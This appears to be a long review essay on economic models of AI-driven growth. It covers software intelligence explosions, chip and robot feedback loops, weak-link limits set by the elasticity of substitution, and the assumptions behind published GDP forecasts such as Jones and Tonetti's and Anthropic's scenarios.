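Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. On the limited data available, a software explosion appears impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They might have to, because small experiments might reveal little about what works at full scale. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and better researchers might get more from each test. Attempts to measure how far labour can replace experiments have been inconclusive. The possible need for larger experiments is a stronger objection to a software explosion than the finding that ideas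 get harder to find, because it could prevent the explosion even if the estimated returns for AI software are right.

Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that text on the internet will grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress past 2028. AI can generate its own training data where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, and much of AI research may be similar. Generating data is harder in biology and other fields that depend on slow physical tests.

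### More researchers or better ones

The equation treats one brilliant researcher as equal to some number of weak ones. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since no number of first-year students could replace a leading AI scientist. He therefore separates efficiency, the amount of work AI does on a given chip, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. A software explosion requires both to improve quickly enough.

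If AI becomes more efficient but no more capable, people still have to do the remaining tasks, and their work increasingly limits the rest of the research. Greater capability without greater efficiency only spreads the same AI workforce over more tasks. In the model, research output can never exceed the combined supply of human and AI labour, so it cannot keep growing unless efficiency improves.

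Tadepalli measures capability by the length of task that AI can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Each doubling of that length automates about 60 percent of the research work that only humans could still do, if research tasks vary in length as the tasks in the test do. He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability, far above the threshold, and 1.07 for efficiency, close to it. He drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and an explosion occurred in 49 percent of the draws.

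Tadepalli does not regard 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. The inputs are rough, and the model leaves out the computing power used for experiments, which could only lower the share if included. It also leaves out full automation and AI with better research judgement than any human, and including either could raise the share. The result is more useful for showing that the rate of efficiency progress matters most. Knowing that rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

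Progress could accelerate even if AI does only part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each improvement in AI must speed up research to sustain the pace of progress without adding people or chips. They measure AI ability with an index that combines many benchmarks. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If returns to research are 1, those 4.5 points must double research productivity, which means raising it by about 15 percent per point. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 percent per point, though it has been rising. On these figures, AI is speeding up its own development, but progress would still slow if companies stopped adding people and chips.

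### The time each cycle takes

In the equation, every improvement in software immediately produces more research, but a company has to design, train and test a new system before it can use it. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time and shows that it limits how explosive progress can be. If no cycle can take less than some minimum time, only finitely many fit into a year, so software can improve faster than exponentially but can't reach infinity in a finite time.

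Training runs can take three months or more. In the example with r = 2, the fifth doubling takes three months. If each new system were twice as efficient as the last and needed three months of training, acceleration would stop there, and software would keep improving 16-fold a year. Progress could be faster if each system brought a larger gain, if companies improved existing models instead of training new ones, or if more efficient methods shortened the training.

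Ord thinks it plausible that progress will accelerate while AI shortens the cycle, then continue at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off. Limits on chips, algorithms or training data could cause the levelling off. Even with such a limit, AI might still cause a lot of disruption. If AI research ran ten times as fast without accelerating further, each year would bring a decade of progress.

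*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats the length of the development cycle as a limit and shows how rising difficulty could end a period of acceleration. Its model adds a case with several companies, in which AI research as a whole can accelerate if improvements spread between them, even when no single company's self-improvement loop is strong enough on its own.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year. They base this on the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to further research and the distance to the limits of efficiency. All three are uncertain, so the figure is more a judgement than a measurement.

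### Adding chips and robots

If software cannot sustain an acceleration alone, AI could also increase the supply of computing power. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) compare three feedback loops. In the first, AI improves software; in the second, it improves chip technology; and in the third, AI and robots build more chip factories. The three researchers describe the note, published by the research institute Forethought, as rough.

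| Feedback loop | Estimated returns | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Chance together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | about 4 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | above 1 | 80% | 90% |

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill start their chip technology estimate from past returns of about 5. They reduce it to 3 because human thinking is only about 60 percent of what goes into chip research. They then double it to 6, since more computing power makes AI systems more capable as well as more numerous, and cut it to 4 because the easiest improvements are gone. They still give this loop only a 65 percent chance, partly because experts think current chipmaking methods are approaching their physical limits.

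The same argument applies to chip production as to a fully automated economy. Robots can build more robots, and better technology pushes returns above 1 unless raw materials become scarce.

Returns from different loops add up. A software loop with returns of 0.7 and a chip loop with returns of 0.5 would each fade alone, but together their returns total 1.2 and progress accelerates. This is why the chances in the last column rise, though by less than they would if the loops were independent, because all three weaken if extra intelligence turns out to help little with research.

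The percentages apply only once AI has fully automated the relevant work, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles. They also don't measure how quickly each loop would run. Chip production is the loop most likely to accelerate, but it needs factories and robots, while companies can update software in months or less. If a software explosion fails, growth could therefore still accelerate years later through hardware.

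### A network of research sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) puts these loops into a model of the whole economy. In the model, separate research sectors improve AI software, computing hardware and the technology for producing other goods. Progress in one sector can make research in another more productive. For example, better chips run more AI researchers, which can then improve software, chips or other technology.

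The model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better software and hardware supply more AI labour for research, which improves both further. In the economic loop, AI labour and better technology raise output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

Economists state the condition exactly by listing everything that can accumulate, such as software, hardware and capital, and measuring how strongly each one speeds up the growth of every other. They arrange these numbers in a table, or matrix, whose largest eigenvalue measures how much an improvement is amplified each time its effects pass through the whole system. If the eigenvalue is above 1, each round of improvement leads to a bigger one and growth accelerates.

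Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, report that growth would become explosive if AI automated just 13 percent of the tasks in every sector, and that automating 8 percent would double the economy's steady growth rate.

A simplified calculation gives the same threshold. Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks everywhere, and the supply of AI labour rises by 1 percent. Research effort then rises by f percent. With returns of about 1 in software and 5 in chips, software improves by f percent and chips by 5f percent. Output rises by another f percent because AI helps to produce goods, and by about 0.5f percent because general technology improves and capital grows with it. If spending on chips rises in line with output, these gains add up to a further 7.5f percent increase in the supply of AI labour. The loop sustains itself when that increase is at least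 1 percent, which requires f to be at least about 13 percent.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter:

| Assumption | Share of tasks AI must automate |
|---|---|
| Returns of 1 in software and 5 in chips | 13% |
| Software returns of 0.5 | 14% |
| Higher output buys no extra chips | 17% |
| Chip returns of 2 | 22% |
| No automation of chip research | 40% |

The low threshold depends mostly on chip research. Halving the returns to software research barely changes the threshold, but leaving out the automation of chip research triples it. This dependence is a weak point because the high returns to chip research are inferred from decades of rapid progress that may not continue.

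Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also simulate a case in which AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors. In the model, economic output then becomes infinite (a singularity) within six years. This result depends much more on software. In the simplified calculation, software contributes 1 and the other sectors together contribute 5 percent of 6.5, or about 0.33. The total of 1.33 is above the threshold of 1. If chip returns were 2 instead of 5, the total would still be 1.18. But if software returns were below about 0.67, the total would fall below 1 and growth would not keep accelerating. Tadepalli's range for software returns, 0.45 to 2.52, includes values on both sides of 0.67.

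Davidson, Halperin and colleagues point out that an economy with a total just above 1 could take many decades to explode. An explosion within six years requires a strong loop and full automation of software research from the start, so the six years don't include the time AI takes to reach full automation.

The simulation also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, so plentiful AI labour in some tasks can always make up for scarce human labour in others. If tasks are harder to substitute for one another, those that only people can do increasingly limit output, and the feedback weakens as AI labour grows. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Their result then depends on how fast automation continues, not on a fixed 13 percent of tasks. They describe their finding as a statement about what is possible.

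### From better AI to higher GDP

Even a software explosion would not immediately raise GDP. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI, from broad ones, which help produce other goods and services. The software loop requires only narrow capabilities, so AI could become extremely good at writing code and finding better algorithms while improving slowly at nursing, management or construction.

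Such a split is plausible because AI learns fastest where a computer can check its answers. Some of the progress in coding and mathematics may carry over to other work, but Ord notes that even unlimited computing power might not be enough for AI to excel at tasks without a clear way to judge the results. A benchmark that mostly tests the fastest-improving skills can fail to show this split.

AI companies' revenue could keep the narrow loop going. As a company's systems improve, its revenue grows and it can buy more chips, even while AI remains a small part of the economy. AI progress could therefore accelerate for some years without GDP growth visibly speeding up. If AI can do only a tenth of the economy's work, for example, making it a thousand times cheaper to run saves at most a tenth of total costs.

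Broad capabilities would remove that limit, but more output would still require physical investment. Chan and colleagues think that even AI better than humans at nearly everything might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments take time, new materials need supply chains, and companies have to comply with regulation. Aschenbrenner argues that automated researchers would solve these problems too. They could shorten the delays by designing better robots and planning experiments more cleverly, but they would still have to wait for factories to open and clinical trials to finish.

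Automating AI research could therefore bring AGI forward by years, but fast growth by less. In the Anthropic Institute's scenarios for the US economy, faster AI research adds little to GDP by 2030. A forecaster who expects AI research to be automated in 2028 still has to estimate how long automating the rest of the economy would take, which could be anywhere from a few years to several decades.

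## Which tasks could hold growth back?

How long it takes to automate the rest of the economy matters because a few tasks that still require people can limit the output of all the others. Economists call such tasks weak links. Charles Jones, who has done much to develop this argument, expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era and thinks growth may well accelerate. But he argues that the large gains will come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which could take decades.

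Economists also call this the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Cold weather had made the seals brittle, and the shuttle's other parts could not make up for it, however good they were. Research has weak links too. In Jones's example, a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

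### When some tasks become free

A production function can combine tasks instead of capital and labour. The usual version has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (a₁ × Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂ × Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output, Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task done, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The weights a₁, a₂ and so on add up to 1. If every task starts at an output of 1, each weight equals that task's share of total spending.

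At an elasticity of 0.5 the formula becomes much simpler:

Y = 1 ÷ (a₁/Y₁ + a₂/Y₂ + …)

Suppose AI takes over tasks that account for 30 percent of spending, while people keep doing the other 70 percent. Output starts at 1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7), or 1. If AI does ten times as much of its tasks, output rises to 1 ÷ (0.03 + 0.7), or 1.37. However much more AI does, output cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. These figures assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. At an elasticity of 1, the same tenfold increase would double output, and further increases could raise it without limit.

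If tasks that account for a share s of spending become free and workers stay where they are, output therefore rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s). But the people who used to do those tasks can move to the remaining ones. If people did all the work to begin with, 30 percent of the workforce can move, which raises the labour in each remaining task by a factor of 1.43. Output rises by that factor again, to 2.04 times its original level, and the formula becomes 1 ÷ (1 − s)². This assumes the newcomers are as good at the work as the people already doing it. Retraining takes time, so output in a real economy would start near 1.43 times its original level and move toward 2.04 times.

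For any other elasticity σ, the exponent on 1 ÷ (1 − s) is σ ÷ (1 − σ) if workers stay and 1 ÷ (1 − σ) if they move. The table shows the economy's potential output as a multiple of today's.

| Share of spending that becomes free | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.3, workers stay | Elasticity 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.43 | 2.04 | 1.17 | 1.66 |
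| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 95% | 20 | 400 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

As the share of tasks automated, s, approaches 1, output grows without limit, and most of the gain comes at the end. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and workers move to the tasks that remain, automating the first 90 percent of tasks multiplies output by 100, and going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies it by 100 again.

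Weak links therefore do more to delay fast growth than to rule it out. Suppose tasks worth another 5 percent of today's spending become free each year, and workers move to the remaining tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, output grows by about 15 percent a year for the first ten years and 50 percent a year for the next eight. At 0.3, the figures are 10 and 33 percent. These are upper limits, because no automated task will be completely free. But on these figures, a low elasticity produces slow growth only if automation is also slow.

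*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calculates how much unlimited free software would raise output if workers did not move to other work. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so output would rise by 2 percent at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and by less than 1 percent at 0.3. The calculation leaves out any further automation that cheap software makes possible, which is the main reason to expect a larger effect.

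The second example is all cognitive labour, which Jones and Tonetti assume receives half of all labour income, or a third of GDP. Unlimited free cognitive work would then raise output by 50 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, but by only about 19 percent at 0.3. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, also gives 19 percent, but for cognitive work that makes up half of all inputs. The formula produces that result at an elasticity of 0.2.

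These examples assume that every cognitive worker is left idle. If they all moved to the physical work that still needs people, and did it as well as the people already doing it, the labour available for that work would double. At an elasticity of 0.3, the gain would then be 48 percent instead of 19. Either gain is a one-time rise in the level of output, and even a 50 percent gain spread over a decade adds only about 4 percentage points a year to growth.

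### Cheap computers and the elasticity

The argument works only if the elasticity is well below 1, and Jones's favourite evidence that it is comes from the history of computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so much more of it as its price fell that computers' share of income would have grown. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of private business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent.

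An elasticity below 1 produces this kind of fall. In the example above, when AI's output on its tasks rises tenfold, their share of spending drops from 30 to 4 percent. Computers also took on new tasks after 2000, which should have raised their share. The decline is therefore good evidence that computing has been a poor substitute for other inputs, but weaker evidence about machines that could do the remaining tasks themselves. The figures also come from a December 2024 statistical release, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI chips.

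Jones and Tonetti also cite estimates of how easily capital replaces labour (the elasticity of substitution). The average in one review of many studies was 0.3, and more recent papers report values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper bounds on the elasticity between tasks, because the estimates already include firms' ability to shift tasks to machines. This leaves much room for judgement in choosing a value. Their January 2026 slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*, used 0.5, their March draft used 0.3, and Bayesian Investor reported 0.2 in July.

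### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti use the history of automation to estimate how quickly weak links disappear. Their data are official statistics on output, capital, labour and income for US private business from 1950 to 2023 and for agriculture from 1950 to 2021. They also include the computer, motor vehicle, retail trade and software industries from 1987 to 2017.

No official series records how many tasks machines do, so the estimates come from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. For each sector, it listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could in principle perform, then estimated how far firms had automated each one at different dates. The average level of automation in private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks still done by people each year.

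Jones and Tonetti also need to assume that the tasks machines take over next have, on average, higher labour costs than the other tasks people still do, because people are relatively unproductive at them. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that work that is hard for people, such as long calculations, tends to be easy for machines, while walking and handling objects are easy for people and hard for machines. Researchers could test the assumption against data on individual tasks, but Jones and Tonetti have not yet done so.

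The assumption lets them estimate how much workers gained from concentrating on fewer tasks. Output per worker, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year. At an elasticity of 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7 percent accounts for at least 2.4 points of that growth (1.7 ÷ 0.7). That leaves about −0.1 points for people getting better at their tasks and all other sources of productivity growth. For overall TFP to have grown by 1.2 percent a year, machines must have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

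Automation adds nothing at the moment a firm switches from a worker to a machine, because the firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterward, as the machine keeps improving. Jones and Tonetti therefore estimate how much growth the economy would have lost if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth. In the industries where they freeze automation in 1987 instead, the loss is 57 percent in motor vehicles, 50 percent in retail and software, and 20 percent in computers. Balsinde's summary of a February 2026 talk, *Past Automation and Future*, puts the overall loss at "around half", which is fair for the industries but too low for private business as a whole.

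The historical finding depends on ChatGPT being roughly right about what machines did in 1950, and in their January 2026 draft Jones and Tonetti called its estimates the "weak link" in the results. If the true automation rate were half as high as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improved in private business would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

### Two simulated futures

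To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, and the extra output funds more research. Weak links slow this feedback but don't stop it.

In the first scenario, automation continues along its historical path. In the May 2026 version of Jones's results, income per person is 4 percent above its old trend by 2040, 15 percent above by 2060 and 38 percent above by 2080. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to about 3 percent over six decades.

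The fastest scenario, Moore's Law Everywhere, is named after the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. In the March draft, they improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, compared with 3.6 in the first scenario. In Jones's May slides, growth reaches 7.3 percent by 2030 and 13 percent by 2040. Income is 3.2 times its old trend in 2040 and 23.5 times in 2050. Growth is somewhat slower in the March draft, but income still becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

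The simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.7 percent, more than double the actual trend. The growth figures had not yet shown such a break with the past, so the simulation's dates make more sense as years after the break than as a calendar forecast.

Jones and Tonetti run each scenario in three versions: machines eventually do every task, the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero without reaching it, or 3 percent of tasks always need people. In the slow scenario, income follows almost the same path in all three for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines can do everything. If some tasks always need people, growth falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. So whether a few tasks will always need people makes little difference this century if automation is slow, but a large difference within a few decades if it is fast.

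A short formula shows approximately whether growth will explode in the middle case, where the human share of tasks keeps shrinking:

(improvement of people + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of total output

Growth explodes if the result is above 1. With historical automation it is (0.5 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3, or about 1. At the computer industry's rate of about 4 percent, it is about 2. The historical case is so close to the threshold that its more exact value fell from 1.40 in the January draft, with an elasticity of 0.5, to 0.95 in the March draft, with 0.3. Yet projected income in 2040 barely changed, from 4 to 3 percent above trend. How far the result is above 1 matters more than whether it is above 1, because even at 1.40, Jones and Tonetti's rough estimate put the explosion 178 years away.

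In the same model, if labour's share of income stays stable, income per person grows at about the rate at which people improve plus the automation rate divided by (1 − σ). If the elasticity σ is 0.3, growth of 30 percent a year requires machines to take over roughly a sixth of the remaining tasks every year, about ten times the historical pace. The human share of tasks would fall from 19 percent to about 3 percent in ten years. Machines would also have to improve fast enough to keep their own tasks from becoming the bottleneck. Someone who expects AI to do nearly all work within a decade can therefore accept the weak-links argument and still forecast explosive growth.

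### Disputing the speed

The blog Bayesian Investor, which forecasts at least 30 percent growth by 2040, has this kind of disagreement with Jones. It expects Jones's model would give a similar forecast if it assumed faster automation. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems whose learning carries over from one task to another. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general physical labour as well as a typical person by around 2030, while Jones's slow scenario implies the 2040s or later. The blog attributes nearly all of the disagreement about growth to this difference.

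Bayesian Investor also attributes the slow growth in Jones's model almost entirely to the low elasticity. But the "Moore's Law Everywhere" scenario in the March draft uses the same elasticity as the slow scenario and still produces rapid growth, because machines improve faster. The assumed pace of automation therefore matters at least as much as the elasticity.

Jones and Tonetti list several tasks that they expect people to keep doing for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor predicts that AI will be more productive than people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. The main evidence is that AI can complete longer and longer tasks on computers, and Bayesian Investor infers that the same trend will hold for physical work. That inference is the least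 certain part of the argument, because robots also need reliable hardware and manufacturers have to build them in large numbers.

Jones's examples suggest a longer wait. More than 20 years have passed since self-driving cars completed a 2005 race organised by DARPA, the US military research agency. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists, and that they earn more, because their job involves more than reading scans. Both cases show that a machine can become good at a job's central task long before it can do the whole job. But they mostly concern narrow systems, and a more general AI might learn the remaining tasks sooner.

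### Disputing the model

Dominic Coey (2026) objects to the model's structure in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. Coey points out that an economist of ten years ago would have recognised its basic parts, and suggests several changes to reflect recent progress in AI.

In the model, every new idea improves productivity across all tasks. Coey instead expects companies to aim their research at the weak links, because that is where the rewards will be. Under the model's formula, he is right about the rewards. Once other tasks are free, all spending goes to the remaining ones, and improving them by 1 percent raises total output by 1 percent. But companies also had reasons to work on weak links during the past 70 years, and the measured automation rate already includes the results. His objection implies much faster growth only if AI makes such research more successful as well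 as more profitable.

The model also has a single stock of ideas and doesn't treat ideas that improve AI separately, so it leaves out the software feedback loop, which could shorten the wait for machines that can do the remaining tasks. Coey adds that AI may help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments, so the returns to research that Jones and Tonetti take from past data may not hold. His evidence for this is so far anecdotal.

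He also proposes adding digital workers, a kind of labour that firms can increase by investing. Machines and people are already perfect substitutes within each task in the model, so digital workers are another kind of machine. They speed up growth substantially only if they can do tasks that existing machines cannot, so the question is again one of speed.

Coey's last suggestion, a bigger change, is to let better computers make people better at human tasks. The model rules this out, although many people use AI to help with work they still do themselves. If some tasks always needed people, but AI helped people improve at them by 2 percent a year instead of 0.5, long-run growth would also settle at 2 percent instead of 0.5. This would soften the effect of permanent weak links, but growth would be explosive only if people improved far faster.

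The elasticity could change too. Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed and treat new methods as better ways of doing the same tasks, as when farmers replaced the ox and plough with a tractor. But companies can sometimes redesign a product to avoid a task. A builder who installs prewired, factory-made rooms needs less of an electrician's time on site. If such redesign raised the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.75, free cognitive work in Jones and Tonetti's example would make output 3.4 times as large, instead of 1.19 times. Neither side has shown that AI will raise it that far.

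Coey acknowledges that suggesting extensions is much easier than building models that include them. His objections are reasons to doubt that the slow path is a reliable forecast, but he doesn't offer his own growth estimate.

### Physical work, energy and land

AI that works only on computers would leave physical labour as the most obvious weak link. In Jones and Tonetti's example, cognitive labour, other labour and capital each receive a third of income. If AI made cognitive labour free and robots did the same for other labour, the existing stock of buildings and machines would limit output to 1.6 times today's level, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. But firms can invest in more buildings and machines, so that limit would keep rising.

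Investment can also increase the supply of energy. Bayesian Investor expects weak links after 2030 to be mostly things like energy, and argues that the elasticity will then stop mattering. That is only partly right, because scarce energy would limit output through the same formula as scarce labour. The difference is that people can build more power stations. If output needs energy in fixed proportion and the energy supply grows by 10 percent a year, the economy can grow by about 10 percent a year plus the rate at which energy efficiency improves. Energy therefore limits how fast the economy grows more than how large it can eventually become.

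Land and minerals are harder to increase. FAI includes the argument that the world doesn't have enough of the resources it currently uses to produce 30 times today's GDP. Erdil and Besiroglu put the limit at a hundredfold or more, and complain that people who argue from fixed resources usually don't say how much growth those resources would allow.

The task formula gives rough numbers for this disagreement. Suppose natural resources receive 5 percent of income, the top of Trammell and Korinek's range, and everything else becomes free. With a fixed supply of resources, output could rise at most 20-fold at an elasticity of 0.5 and 3.6-fold at 0.3. At an elasticity of 1 there would be no limit. Growth of 30 percent a year would reach the 20-fold limit in about 11 years and the 3.6-fold limit in about five.

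These ceilings rise if people use resources more efficiently. At an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in output would require each unit of land and material to provide five times as much, through higher crop yields, denser building, recycling or new materials. It would also help if people spent more of their extra income on things that use few resources, such as the hypothetical unlimited on-screen entertainment that Conversable Economist describes. Existing estimates of the elasticity come from much smaller changes, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if output grew 20-fold while the supply of land stayed the same.

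## How far does a growth forecast depend on the date of AGI?

Weak links and scarce resources limit how fast output can grow once AI can do most work. A growth forecast for a particular decade also depends on when AI reaches that point, and some of the best-known forecasts of fast growth don't include a date.

The table below lists six prominent claims. Moll and Imas quote the claims by Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Douglas. The News International's *Elon Musk’s 2027 AI forecast* (2026) reports Musk's, and EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports one by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. Its central milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, reached when an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

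| Who | When stated | Date assumed for AI | Growth, and by when | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | AGI by about 2027 | 30% a year or more, in the decade ahead | AI automates AI research, then removes the other obstacles |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | No headline rate, but a fast-growing robot economy from 2028 | AI speeds up its own development, then designs robots and factories |
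| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | "Powerful AI" possibly as early as 2026 | 10–15% a year, no fixed date | AI speeds up science and other cognitive work |
| Sholto Douglas | 2026 | None | 100% a year, in the 2030s | Number only |
| Elon Musk | September 2026 | None | 4% in 2027 | Number only |
| Jack Clark | October 2026 | "Singularity-like" conditions before 2030 | US GDP of $44 trillion in 2030 | Same figure as a scenario from Anthropic's economic model |

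Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo's team both describe the steps by which AI would lead to growth, so a delay in the first step delays the rest. If AGI came in 2032 instead of 2027, Aschenbrenner's argument could still be right, but growth of 30 percent would start about five years later. Amodei has written at length about how AI could speed up biology and other sciences, but his range of 10 to 15 percent growth looks like a rough judgement.

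Musk's forecast will be the easiest to check because it covers a single year. Federal Reserve policymakers' median growth forecast for 2027 was 2.4 percent. Musk gave no date for AGI, and growth of 4 percent would not require AGI.

Clark's figure is probably not an independent forecast. He helped direct Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the company's economic model. It puts US GDP in 2030 at $34.1 trillion in its modest scenario, $36.3 trillion in its substantial one and $44.4 trillion in its extreme one. To reach the extreme figure, the economy would have to grow by about 10 percent a year on average from mid-2026. Clark called a $44 trillion economy outlandish, and the economists who built the model give it no probability.

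### Three inputs multiplied together

The model behind Clark's figure does not use a date for AGI. Korinek and colleagues instead describe AI at the start of 2030 with three inputs: the share of the economy's tasks within AI's reach, the share of that work people actually do with AI, and the gain each time they do. If AI can review contracts, for example, that task is within its reach, but law firms might use it for only two contracts in five. The effect on productivity is roughly

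TFP gain = 0.6 × reach × use × gain per task

The 0.6 is labour's share of income, because AI in this model affects only work that people were doing before. Korinek and colleagues measure the gain per task in logarithms, so a gain of 0.3 makes the work 35 percent more productive, 0.45 makes it 57 percent more, and 0.8 makes it 2.2 times as productive.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
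|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks within AI's reach | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Share of that work done with AI | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gain per task | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| The three multiplied | 0.012 | 0.054 | 0.24 |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

No input differs by more than a factor of three between the modest and extreme scenarios, but together they differ by a factor of 20, and so do the gains in GDP. Two people with moderately different views on each input can therefore make very different growth forecasts.

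All three scenarios start from the same estimates of AI's reach and use in mid-2026. Korinek and colleagues estimate reach at 0.14, from data on how people use Anthropic's model Claude at work, and use at 0.10, from Census Bureau surveys of firms. They set the gain per task at between 0.30 and 0.45, based on field trials and the experience of leading firms. The product of these three inputs has to rise about threefold by 2030 in the modest scenario, 11-fold in the substantial one and 38-fold in the extreme one.

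The scenarios differ little before 2028, but the model still provides a benchmark for Musk's forecast. Its equations imply growth of a little over 3 percent during 2027 in the substantial scenario. If AI raised growth to 4 percent that year, its effects would be arriving faster than that scenario assumes.

### Capital, robots and research in the model

GDP rises by more than productivity because automation makes new equipment profitable and firms build more of it. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. The model sets capital at about 3.5 years of output, so the extra capital is worth almost two years of GDP, and investors would have to supply most of it in the few years after 2027. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more investment than historical saving rates would fund. They justify this by pointing out that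 much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and companies can build in a year or two.

The result depends a good deal on how strongly the supply of capital is assumed to respond to higher returns. If it responded only a third as strongly, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21 percent above the path without AI instead of 32 percent. If investors supplied unlimited capital at today's rate of return, GDP would be 43 percent above that path. A forecaster who is right about AI in 2030 could therefore still be wrong by a factor of two about its effect on GDP.

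Unemployment also reduces output. In the extreme scenario, almost 12 percent of the workforce is out of work in 2030, because displaced office workers take time to find jobs in other occupations and their wages fall slowly. If those wages adjusted immediately, far fewer people would lose their jobs and GDP would be about 37 percent above the path without AI.

The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, so AI can do the work of only cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of US workers. In the model, people continue to do all the physical work they do now.

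Feedback from AI to research is weak in the model. A richer economy spends more on research, but the extra ideas accumulate slowly. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would have been without AI. New ideas also don't make AI better at further tasks. To represent a software explosion, a user has to choose higher values for reach and gain per task, so the model can't be used to test whether one will happen.

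Anthropic says that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, along with rapid adoption. The scenario therefore implicitly assumes an early date for automated AI research, although the equations don't include one. Some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. More than one reviewer argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

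### What the public's expectations imply

In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about the model's inputs. Respondents predicted when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also estimated how much people would use AI, how much time it would save and how often it would work without a person.

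The median answers correspond to a reach of 0.44, a use of 0.40 and a gain per task of 0.44. The public therefore expects AI to be able to do almost as much as in the extreme scenario, but expects use and gains close to those in the substantial one. When Korinek and colleagues ran each person's answers through the model, the median result was GDP 8.6 percent above the path without AI in 2030, with growth of 5.3 percent. Growth for the middle half of respondents ranged from 3 to 10 percent. (Anthropic gives a GDP gain of 10 percent for the "typical respondent", which is about what the model's equations produce for someone who gives the median answer to every question.)

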